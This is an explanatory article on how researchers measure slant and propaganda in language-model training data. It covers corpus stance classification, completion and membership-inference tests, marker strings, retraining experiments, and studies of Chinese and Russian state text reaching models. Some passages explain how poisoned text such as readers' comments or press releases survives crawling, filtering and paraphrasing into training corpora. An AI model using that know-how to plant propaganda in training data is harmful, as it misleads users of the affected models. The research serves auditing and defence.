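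A search for a known falsehood also finds pages that correct it, because they use the same words. Suppose there is a false rumour that Brindlow ink causes asthma. Searching for "Brindlow ink causes asthma" will return pages that spread the rumour, but also a fact-check headed "No evidence that Brindlow ink causes asthma". If 300 of 1,000 hits assert the claim, 600 deny it and 100 only report that people believe it, the raw count makes the corpus look full of misinformation when most of the pages are correcting it. Website ratings don't solve this. A fact-checking site may contain more false claims per page than a propaganda site, because it quotes each one to refute it.

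After the search, a person or a model has to read each hit and decide what position it takes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) tried this two-step method on political opinions in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* They searched five open corpora for keywords from 32 US Supreme Court cases, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. In Dolma, the training corpus of the Allen Institute's first Olmo models, they collected between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. They then had a Llama model score from 1 to 5 how far each document supported a given opinion on the case, or mark the document as unrelated.

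One document shows why the second step is necessary. A search on a gun control case returned a long article about Barack Obama's record on guns. It mentions his support for the District of Columbia's handgun ban, the fears of gun owners, and a promise to leave people's rifles and shotguns alone. The article uses keywords from both sides throughout, so a word count would not show which side it favours, if either.

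Xu and colleagues compared the model's scores with a human reader's and found a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two human readers reached 0.76 with each other on a smaller set, so the model was not much worse than a second person. Judging truth would be harder for a model than judging opinion, because if it had learned the asthma rumour from a similar corpus, it might mark the false pages as accurate and the corrections as wrong.

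### Classifying a random sample

A search finds only what the investigator thought to look for. To learn how slanted a corpus is overall, researchers can classify a random sample of its documents. The most extensive work of this kind covers the training data of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It examines Olmo 2's two pretraining collections, Dolma and Dolmino, and two post-training sets, one of example answers and one of pairs of better and worse answers.

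The researchers used Llama 3.1-70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, to label each document left, neutral or right. They prompted it to consider partisan language, agreement with progressive or conservative policies, and whether the framing was one-sided. They chose this model and prompt after comparing several on news articles that already had labels.

| Data | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
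|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (pretraining) | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino (later pretraining) | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Example answers (post-training) | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Answer pairs (post-training) | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Most documents in every set were neutral. In a later analysis of Olmo 3's data and two other corpora, the neutral documents included casual conversation, computer code and arithmetic problems. Left-leaning documents dealt more often with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning documents dealt more often with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Both groups covered many of the same subjects, such as the federal government and relations with China.

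With nearly 300,000 documents in the sample, the sampling error in Dolma's 4.2 per cent would rarely reach a tenth of a percentage point. But the sample is still far too small to find rare material. If a corpus of 9.7 billion documents contained four thousand Brindlow pages, the sample would most likely include none of them.

### Testing the classifier

Classifier errors are a much bigger problem than chance. On 4,434 news articles with known labels, the classifier was right 75 per cent of the time. It found 66 per cent of the left-leaning articles and the same share of the right-leaning ones, but it mislabelled 14.1 per cent of the neutral articles as left and only 5.5 per cent as right. That is a ratio of 2.6 to 1, close to the ratios of 2.8 and 3.1 in the pretraining data.

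False alarms matter more in a web corpus than in the test. In the test, the classifier mistook about as many neutral articles for left-leaning ones as left-leaning articles for neutral ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out. In a corpus where well over nine in ten documents are neutral, the classifier has many more chances to mistake a neutral document for a slanted one than the reverse.

A corpus with no slanted documents could get almost exactly the same results from the classifier as Dolma did. If 30 per cent of it resembled the neutral news in the test, and the rest was recipes and computer code that the classifier never mistook for politics, the classifier would label 4.2 per cent of the corpus left and about 1.7 per cent right. Dolma probably doesn't contain that much news, but blogs, forum arguments and government pages might cause the same mistakes. The shares in the table therefore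 can't establish on their own that the pretraining data leans left. The post-training ratios of 11.8 and 6.3 are too high for these mistakes to explain, unless the classifier makes different mistakes on chatbot conversations than on news.

The researchers also compared the two sides without the classifier, by counting documents whose web addresses belonged to news outlets with a known leaning.

| Data | Documents from left-leaning outlets | Documents from right-leaning outlets | Left share before weighting | Left share after weighting |
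|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 2,624 | 486 | 84% | 59.3% |
| Dolmino | 2,612 | 375 | 87% | 65.3% |
| RefinedWeb | 2,617 | 433 | 86% | 62% |

RefinedWeb is the web corpus behind the Falcon models. In all three corpora, the weighting counts each document from a right-leaning outlet about 3.7 times as heavily as one from a left-leaning outlet, presumably because the list had about 3.7 times as many left-leaning outlets. The better column depends on why the list was uneven. If the web has more left-leaning outlets, a model trains on more of them, and the higher figure is the relevant one. If the list's compilers missed many right-leaning outlets, the higher figure is too high.

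Both columns show a left lean, so the direction is probably right for news, but the size is much less certain. After weighting, Dolma has about 1.5 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, roughly half the classifier's ratio. These outlets also supply only about 1 per cent of the sampled documents, and the count is weak evidence of the political content of the other 99 per cent. The researchers later repeated the classification with two newer models together, on the data for Olmo 3 and two other corpora. The ratios for pretraining data were lower, from 1.7 to 2.6. I would trust these more than the first set, but they don't remove the basic difficulty.

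### Comparing the slant of a corpus with the slant of a model

The same researchers went on to ask whether models take the positions that are common in their training data. They chose eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state and environmental protection, and had a model decide whether each politically relevant document supported a policy, opposed it or was neutral. The stance of a corpus on an issue is

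(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. It runs from −1, if every document that takes a side is opposed, to +1, if every one is in favour. For restrictive migration policy in Dolma, 3 per cent of the documents supported it, 7 per cent opposed it and 90 per cent were neutral, so the stance was (3 − 7) / (3 + 7) = −0.4. For an expanded welfare state, with 32 per cent in support and 4 per cent opposed, it was +0.78. The formula ignores neutral documents, so a corpus with three supporting pages and seven opposing ones would also score −0.4, even if it held a billion pages about something else.

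People do not always agree on what counts as support. Two people labelled a set of documents, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for migration but only 0.39 for free-market economic policy.

The researchers then measured the models' own stances from their answers to policy statements, and compared these with the stances in the training data. The correlation averaged 0.87 across seven pairs of models and datasets. For the Olmo 2 base model it was 0.88 with Dolma and 0.91 with Dolmino, and for the post-trained versions it was 0.92 or 0.93 with their post-training data. A correlation of 0.87 is very high for social science, but each one rests on only eight points, one for each issue. A standard method for finding the margin of error converts the correlation r to

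z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. With r = 0.87 and n = 8, z is 1.33 and its standard error 0.45. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a range from about 0.43 to 0.98. The true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect. Averaging seven correlations helps less than it might seem to, because they all use the same eight issues and five of them involve versions of one model.

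For the same reason, the small rise from 0.88 to 0.93 can't show whether a model picked up its politics in pretraining or post-training.

Even a perfect correlation would not identify the responsible corpus, because the corpora are so alike. The stances in Dolma, Dolmino, RefinedWeb and the Pile, an older open corpus, correlated with one another at 0.97 to 0.99. If a model correlates with Dolma at 0.88, and Dolma correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.99, then the model's correlation with RefinedWeb must be between 0.80 and 0.94, whether or not the model ever trained on RefinedWeb. A model and a corpus might also be alike simply because both reflect common opinion. Most English-language writers who take a side on environmental protection favour it, so any large collection of English text, and any model that learned from one, will tend to favour it too.

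The Supreme Court study used more questions and found a weaker match. Xu and colleagues correlated eight models' opinions on the 32 cases with those in the corpora and those of Americans who answered the same questions in a survey. Two versions of Olmo correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. By the same method as before, the range for 0.63 is about 0.36 to 0.80. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the survey. Exceptions included the larger Llama 3 model, which correlated at 0.48 with Democratic voters and 0.53 with RedPajama, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

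One study found no significant correlation between Olmo's opinions and its post-training data, which seems to conflict with the 0.93 correlation in the other study. But only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in one post-training set, and only 10 in the other, so the study could have missed a real relationship.

Only the two Olmo models had trained on exactly the corpus that the team examined. For the other open models, the public corpora were at best similar to the real training data. GPT-4o's opinions matched Dolma, RedPajama and a third open corpus, OSCAR, significantly better than they matched the survey respondents. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, and the three corpora are so similar politically that the match would probably look much the same whether GPT-4o had trained on all of them or on none.

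## Showing that a particular model was trained on the material

Praise of Brindlow that appears in Common Crawl may never have reached the model, and most leading developers don't release the records that would show whether it did. Outsiders can estimate how much of a crawl usually reaches a training corpus, or test the model for traces of the text.

### How much of a crawl reaches a model

The odds are against any given page, since Olmo 3's developers kept roughly one web document for every eighty in the crawls they started from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that outsiders add to other people's pages, such as readers' comments. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

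P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from one Common Crawl release. In a simulation that did not alter the real sites, extraction kept the added text 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that still had it passed the filters used to build Olmo 3's corpus. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13 per cent. Out of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 would have comments, 2,440 would still contain the added text after extraction, and 134 would enter the corpus.

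Much of the loss is unrelated to quality. Rules on matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, a filter for English kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of what remained. An English comment is therefore more likely than average to be kept, while a Ukrainian one has almost no chance. A developer building a Ukrainian model would use different filters and get a very different figure.

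Graf and colleagues also checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements. Ad networks usually fill a slot after the page opens in a browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that do this. A Brindlow banner will therefore almost never reach a model through Common Crawl. But they did not count sponsored articles and commission links, which publishers write into the page themselves, as the shop did with its praise of Brindlow.

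Curated corpora can also contain pages from propaganda sites. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched for domains linked to the Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin sites that NewsGuard tested chatbots on. In Nemotron, a corpus that NVIDIA curated, the part rated high quality had 21,998 matching documents, or 30 per million, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part. However, Brandizzi classed only about 2.68 per cent of the matching pages in Common Crawl as hard propaganda, and the same share of the 21,998 would be about 590 documents. Two thirds of the Common Crawl matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and ordinary newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia also have "pravda", which means "truth", in their names.

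Developers also train on text that no public crawl contains, such as licensed news archives, scanned books and users' conversations. Even if Common Crawl had no page about Brindlow, a model could have learned to favour the brand from a trade magazine's archive.

### The completion test

If a model can reproduce a long, unusual passage word for word, it has probably trained on those words. The completion test checks for this kind of memorisation:

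1. Choose a distinctive passage from the page, for example 50 tokens long.
2. Give the model the first 25 tokens.
3. Let it write the next 25, taking the most probable token each time.
4. Compare the result with the real continuation.

The test works best on a base model, which continues the text it is given. It can still work on commercial chatbots, and Waight and colleagues used a version of it to look for memorised phrases from Chinese state media.

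A match is stronger evidence if the passage is hard to predict. A model that had never trained on the passage, but had an even chance of guessing each token, would get all 25 right about once in 34 million attempts (0.5²⁵). If the passage were a standard copyright notice and the chance were 90 per cent per token, the model would succeed 7 per cent of the time. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) puts the risk of a false match at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. After "1 2 3 4" there is only one plausible continuation, so a match is not evidence of training. Many real matches are weak evidence for the same reason. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found many software licences and other boilerplate among the passages that a small Olmo 2 model had memorised from its training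 data.

### Russian and Chinese propaganda in Llama 3.1

In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that searched Common Crawl for propaganda and then ran completion tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. The model is one of the few public base models of its size, and its training data ends in December 2023. The testers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the original.

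| Material | In Common Crawl | Did Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable, since most of it is newer than the model's data |
| One article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, from January 2023 | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 archived pages in 2023 | No |
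| Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms | Empty shells in every page checked | No |
| Paid press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Yes, in the cases reported |

The RT article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Glassbridge's own articles failed because the sites load their text with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. The press releases on the same sites were plain text, and Llama reproduced one of them almost verbatim. It came from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and advertised a documentary on the Iraq War.

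The audit establishes only that the Pravda site's pages are in the crawl. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that they "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Even if a single crawl of two billion pages had contained all 40,000 of them, they would be 20 pages in a million before any filtering. Page counts can't establish whether so few pages can change a model's answers.

The RT result is much stronger evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how common such cases are, because DFRLab does not say how many RT articles it tried. If Llama could complete half of them, it would have memorised a great deal of Russian state media, but far less if it could complete only one in five hundred.

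### When a completion test misleads

Llama may have failed to reproduce Reliable Russian News because Meta filtered the site out, or because Llama trained on all 10,000 pages and memorised none of them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of one billion and eight billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, after inserting chosen passages between 0 and 256 times. How well a model memorised a passage depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on the larger corpus. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, thirty times the larger *Hubble* corpus, so a completion test would usually find no trace of a page that appeared once.

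Models usually memorise only text that many sites have copied. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models had memorised some popular books so thoroughly that a short opening passage was enough to start reconstructing one. Text from an obscure propaganda site has few copies, so a model is less likely to have memorised it.

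A successful completion can also mislead, because a model can complete a passage without having been trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues collected 50-token passages that their models could complete, deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted passages. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. Some of the passages had survived in the corpus as near-copies or shorter fragments, and others were easy to predict.

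Near-copies are common in propaganda and advertising because sites repost each other's articles with small changes. CGTN distributed its press release through PR Newswire, a service that sends releases to many outlets, so Llama could have learned the text without training on any Glassbridge page. Reposts on other sites may also help explain why Llama memorised the RT article, since deduplication would normally reduce 17 captures of one page to one or a few, and models seldom memorise a page from one exposure. In both cases Llama almost certainly trained on the wording, but to show which website it came from, an investigator would need further evidence, such as a misprint found only in one site's version.

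### Membership inference

A model may find a page slightly easier to predict after training on it, even if it can't reproduce a sentence. Membership inference is a statistical test for this effect. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which is its average surprise per token and which pretraining works to reduce. A low loss might mean that the model trained on the page, or just that the page is full of clichés. Better tests therefore use a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the page:

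score(x) = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

If the Brindlow page has a loss of 2.45 under the reference model and 2.40 under the tested one, its score is 0.05. The investigator concludes that the tested model trained on the page if the score is above a chosen threshold.

The false positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that the test wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the test miss more training texts. Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy over all thresholds by its AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

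### Why the false positive rate is hard to know

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can establish the false positive rate for a large commercial model. To learn whether a score of 0.05 is unusual, an investigator would need to know what scores the page gets from similar models that were not trained on it. Making those models would require the developer's data and methods, and the money to repeat a very expensive training run.

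A common substitute is to test the model on pages published after its training data ends. But those pages also differ in other ways. A page from 2026 may describe printers that did not exist in 2024, which alone makes the page harder for the model to predict.

Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives avoids the difference in dates, but publication also leads other people to write about the text online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict their text more easily with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. Similarly, a model could predict a Brindlow slogan easily because customers quote it, even if the developer had excluded all the company's own pages.

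The choice of comparison texts can greatly affect the result. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested how well a model's loss separated twelve famous sentences from other text. The AUC was 0.83 against the same kind of sentences with a word changed, and 0.94 against newly written sentences in a different style.

Rewording also weakens the tests. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) trained models on paraphrased documents and then tested for the originals. Nine membership tests became much less accurate, although the paraphrases kept the meaning. This makes propaganda harder to trace, because some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues simulated this rewriting, claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived on 65 per cent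 of pages. A model could learn the claim that Brindlow makes the best printer without training on the shop's wording.

Other evidence may be available in court. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling on training with books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US copyright case, relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any test of the model.

### Results on models with known training data

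Researchers can measure false positives properly when they know what a model trained on. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) went furthest in supplying the missing comparison models, training more than 4,000. Each trained on a random half of a pool of web text, so about half the models had trained on any given document. Under realistic conditions, when models trained on each document only once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was only 0.55 for the largest model, which had about a billion weights.

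The most recent results on larger models come from *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), which ran 18 membership tests on Olmo 2 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, after matching the training and comparison texts for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. One of the simplest tests, which adjusts the loss for how far a standard program can compress the text, had the best average AUC, 0.68. On pretraining data, where most web pages would be, that test scored 0.57 on the smallest model and 0.61 on the largest. Overall scores rose up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off, so even larger models may not be much easier to test. Deliberately mismatching the two sets of texts changed some AUCs by as much as 0.42, which is enough to make a useless test look accurate.

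In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the tests under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of Olmo 2's training with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in 7,814 documents of their own. They chose each inserted document by coin toss from a pair of similar documents. The Allen Institute's original model could serve as an almost perfect reference.

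Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average, relative to the document's partner. With the false positive rate set at 1 per cent, the test detected only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. If 2 in every 1,000 pages that an investigator checked were in the training data, more than 99 per cent of the flagged pages would be false alarms. Repeated documents were much easier to detect. In a set of scientific papers, the test detected 6 per cent of those inserted once, 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times, though the figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each.

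Nik Khah found that repetition had much less effect. Using an index of Olmo 2's pretraining corpus, he counted exact copies of sentences from six novels. The model's loss separated these sentences only weakly from altered versions, with an AUC of about 0.6 whether a sentence had a handful of copies or several hundred. The AUC reached 0.83 for famous sentences with a median of about 1,200 copies, but people also quote and imitate such sentences, so the model might find them easy to predict for other reasons. The two studies do not really conflict, because Banaei and colleagues tested whole documents late in training with an excellent reference model, while Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words and no reference model for that test. An outsider testing a chatbot for a Brindlow slogan would be in a situation much closer to Nik Khah's.

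A collection of documents is easier to test than a single one, because random variation averages out. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the version of Olmo 2 from before this stage, which anybody can download. After post-training, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

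That is encouraging for anyone investigating a propaganda site with thousands of pages. But each page must be compared with a text that matches it in everything except having been in the training data. Such texts are hard to find, and adding more pages does not correct for bad matches. When Banaei and colleagues compared posts from a question-and-answer site with 13 scientific papers that the model had not trained on, the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. The model had trained on other papers from the same archive, which made these 13 easier to predict. An investigator who compared Reliable Russian News with ordinary newspapers could make the same mistake, because training on any similar propaganda would make the site's articles easier to predict.

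### Random marker strings

A publisher can avoid the problem by adding a marker to the material before publishing it, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The marker is a string chosen at random from a known set of alternatives. The publisher later checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real marker than to the others.

Suppose a printer magazine wants to know whether developers train on its reviews. Before publishing one, it draws a six-digit code at random, 482913, and puts it in a part of the page that crawlers save but readers don't see. There are a million possible codes, from 000000 to 999999. When a new model comes out, the magazine measures the model's loss on each of them in the same position and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model did not train on the page, 482913 has no advantage over any other code, and its chance of ranking first is one in a million.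 In general, for a rank of k or better among N alternatives,

false positive rate ≤ k / N.

The code would therefore have at most a 1 per cent chance of ranking in the top 10,000 by luck. The magazine doesn't need a comparison model, because it knows how it drew the code. But it must count all its attempts. If it marked 100 reviews and reported only the best result, the chance of a false first place would rise to about one in 10,000. The code must also stay off other sites, or the model could learn it there.

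A poor rank is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the material, because extraction may strip out the code or the model may train on it too few times to learn it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hiding several markers in a document, including some that steer its topic. It reports an AUC above 0.86 even after complete paraphrasing.

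Markers don't help much with propaganda that is already online, because nobody put a random code in RT's article in January 2023. The closest equivalent in the Llama audit is a telephone number. When given the name of a company from one of the press releases, Llama reliably produced the company's number, which it was very unlikely to have guessed. But unlike a random code placed on a single page, a company's telephone number also appears on its website and in directories, so Llama may have learned it without training on the press release.

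## Showing that the material caused the leaning

To show that promotional pages caused a chatbot's preference for Brindlow, an investigator has to know how the chatbot would answer if its developer had left those pages out. The developer can find out by training two models in exactly the same way, the first with the pages and the second without. Then

effect of the pages = leaning of the first model − leaning of the second.

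*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines a cause in much the same way, and stresses that it doesn't have to be the only one. If the first model has a leaning of 12 points and the second a leaning of 7, the pages caused 5 of the 12 points, even though the second model still favours Brindlow.

A result of zero is harder to interpret. Suppose the corpus also contains thousands of posts by satisfied customers, and either the pages or the posts would be enough to teach the model the preference. Removing only the pages or only the posts would change nothing, but removing both would eliminate the preference. The size of the effect also depends on what the developer puts in place of the removed text. Praise for a rival printer would reduce the leaning more than recipes would.

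Training results also vary by chance. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of training with the same documents in the same order, they got different results, which they attribute to noise from dividing the work among many processors. Comparing one model trained with the pages to one trained without them is therefore not enough. Suppose three models trained with the pages name Brindlow in 20, 22 and 24 per cent of answers, and three trained without them name it in 13, 15 and 17 per cent. The averages differ by 7 points and the two groups don't overlap, so the pages probably had an effect. With so few runs, a difference of 1 or 2 points could easily be noise.

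Almost nobody runs this experiment on a leading model, because the developer would have to repeat its most expensive training run several times to answer a question about a single brand. Choosing which documents to remove is also difficult. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that any method more elaborate than a word search takes too much computing on a corpus of billions of documents. Researchers therefore train smaller models, repeat a short part of a model's training, give a finished model extra text, or compare answers where the training data already differ.

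### Repeating part of a model's training

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues removed every document in which the key terms of certain factual questions appeared together, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. This removed 30 per cent of the corpus. Such a large deletion also changes how often other words appear and which subjects the corpus covers, and either change might affect the model's answers.

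Nadkarni and colleagues used a method that was more precise and needed less computing. The Allen Institute publishes copies of its Olmo 2 models from many points during training, together with the training data in the order it was used. The team took an early copy, altered some of the documents that came next, repeated that short stretch of training and compared the result with a repeat that used the original documents.

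Their first experiment concerned simple facts, such as the capital of France. They replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, for example "Paris" and "France". These made up 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of the documents in each stretch. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, the team had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was 17 to 44 per cent of the text. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the drop did not come from general damage to the models. Similarly, manuals and repair guides that mention Brindlow without praising it may contribute to the preference for the brand. An investigator who removed only the praise would then underestimate how much of the leaning comes from training data.

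The result also depended on how the team searched for documents. For one set of science questions, replacing the documents that shared the most words with the questions cut the smaller model's accuracy from 90 to 48 per cent. Replacing the documents closest in meaning instead cut it only to 59 per cent.

A further experiment examined gender bias, which is closer to a political or commercial leaning. The models more accurately identified whom "he" or "she" referred to when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of a profession. The team swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions and repeated the training. The bias shrank in both the one-billion-weight and seven-billion-weight models. Because the documents were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the pronouns caused part of the bias.

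All these changes occurred within the first 6,000 steps of training, and the team tested the models immediately afterwards. The rest of pretraining might strengthen or erase such an effect.

### Chinese state text in an open corpus

Waight and colleagues ran six studies of state control of the press. They could not retrain the commercial chatbots, so they began with CulturaX, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens derived from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two collections of state text. One contained newspaper articles that team members had previously traced to government scripts, and the other came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

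The team compared documents by the five-word sequences they shared. If two documents each contain 100 distinct sequences and share 20, their similarity score is 0.2, the lowest score the team counted as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86 per cent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95 per cent.

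More than 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX matched, or 1.64 per cent. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own domain, but Wikipedia's text also appears on other sites. When the team searched for the text itself, the ratio fell to about 12. The match rate was much higher for politics, at 3 to 24 per cent of documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, and close to the overall rate for football and the weather.

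Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known Chinese government or news domains, so counting documents by source website would have missed most of them. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer.

The matches may reflect common official phrases rather than propaganda articles, and the team largely accept this explanation. Most of the matching documents share only some passages with a state article, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items. The team think more of the matches come from standard official language that has spread across the Chinese internet than from newspapers printing the scripts. The study therefore shows that CulturaX contains a great deal of state wording, but 3.1 million is not a count of propaganda articles.

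### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

The second study looked for the same wording in commercial models. The researchers picked the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state text from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 that were typical of the rest. They gave the models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether they completed it, allowing for small differences from the original. The GPT and Claude models reproduced between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, depending on the model, and did so at least as often as for the ordinary phrases.

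The team checked whether the endings of the state phrases were simply easy to guess by counting how many different endings followed each opening in a sample of 9.5 million Chinese documents. Only one ending appeared for 44 per cent of the ordinary openings, compared with 6 per cent of the state ones. The state phrases were harder to guess, so exposure is the better explanation. The results don't show how much state media the models have memorised overall, because the team deliberately chose the most distinctive phrases.

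### Adding state news to an open model

For the third study, the team needed a model that they could train themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had trained on very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of 64,000 documents:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles based on government scripts.
- **Non-scripted news:** other articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length.
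- **General web text:** Chinese documents from CulturaX that had little or no wording in common with state text.

The team saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents. They then trained each copy on the same 6,706 example instructions, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

Each copy answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instructions, and chose the one more favourable to China. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the newly trained copy won, so 50 per cent means no change. After just 6,400 scripted articles, the win rate was almost 80 per cent. It also rose with the other two sets, but by less. The models' answers to one question, after all 64,000 documents, show how much difference the training could make:

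| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Non-scripted news | No, the political system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

A win rate doesn't measure how far the answers moved, because a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. The team therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately. The scripted news again had the largest effect.

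The general Chinese web text also raised the win rate, perhaps because people often write favourably about their own country, so only the additional effect of the news sets can count as evidence about state media. The gap between the two news sets comes closest to isolating the effect of the scripts, but the team matched the articles only on broad topics such as "business and finance", so they may differ in other ways. Both sets also came from newspapers under state control. To measure the effect of that control, the team would have needed a fourth set of uncensored Chinese-language reporting on the same events, perhaps from Taiwan.

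Differences in post-training can't explain the gap, because every copy was trained on the same instructions. But when the team translated those instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect. Commercial developers do far more post-training, in many languages, so the effect in their models might be weaker still. The choice of model matters less, as the team reached the same conclusions when it repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

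One of the journal's anonymous referees raised the most serious objection. In a commercial corpus, propaganda is a small fraction of the Chinese text and is mixed with neutral and critical documents. Llama 2's extra training used almost nothing but propaganda, so the referee was not surprised that its answers changed. The team concede that text seen late in training probably has more influence than earlier text, and they present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

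At no more than 512 tokens each, the 64,000 articles come to at most 33 million tokens, less than 0.002 per cent of the 2 trillion on which Meta had originally trained Llama 2. But the model received all of them at the very end of its training, so the experiment can't show what the same articles would have done if Meta had scattered them among the original 2 trillion tokens.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

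A model's answers in Chinese should depend more on its Chinese training text than its answers in English do. The third study supports this, since the scripted news had its largest effects in Chinese and in languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English.

The team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing the original language of either. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

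A larger test used language models as judges and found the same pattern in four models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, so each also judged its own answers. To check for judging errors, the team had three assistants label some of the pairs. Correcting the results with these labels barely changed them.

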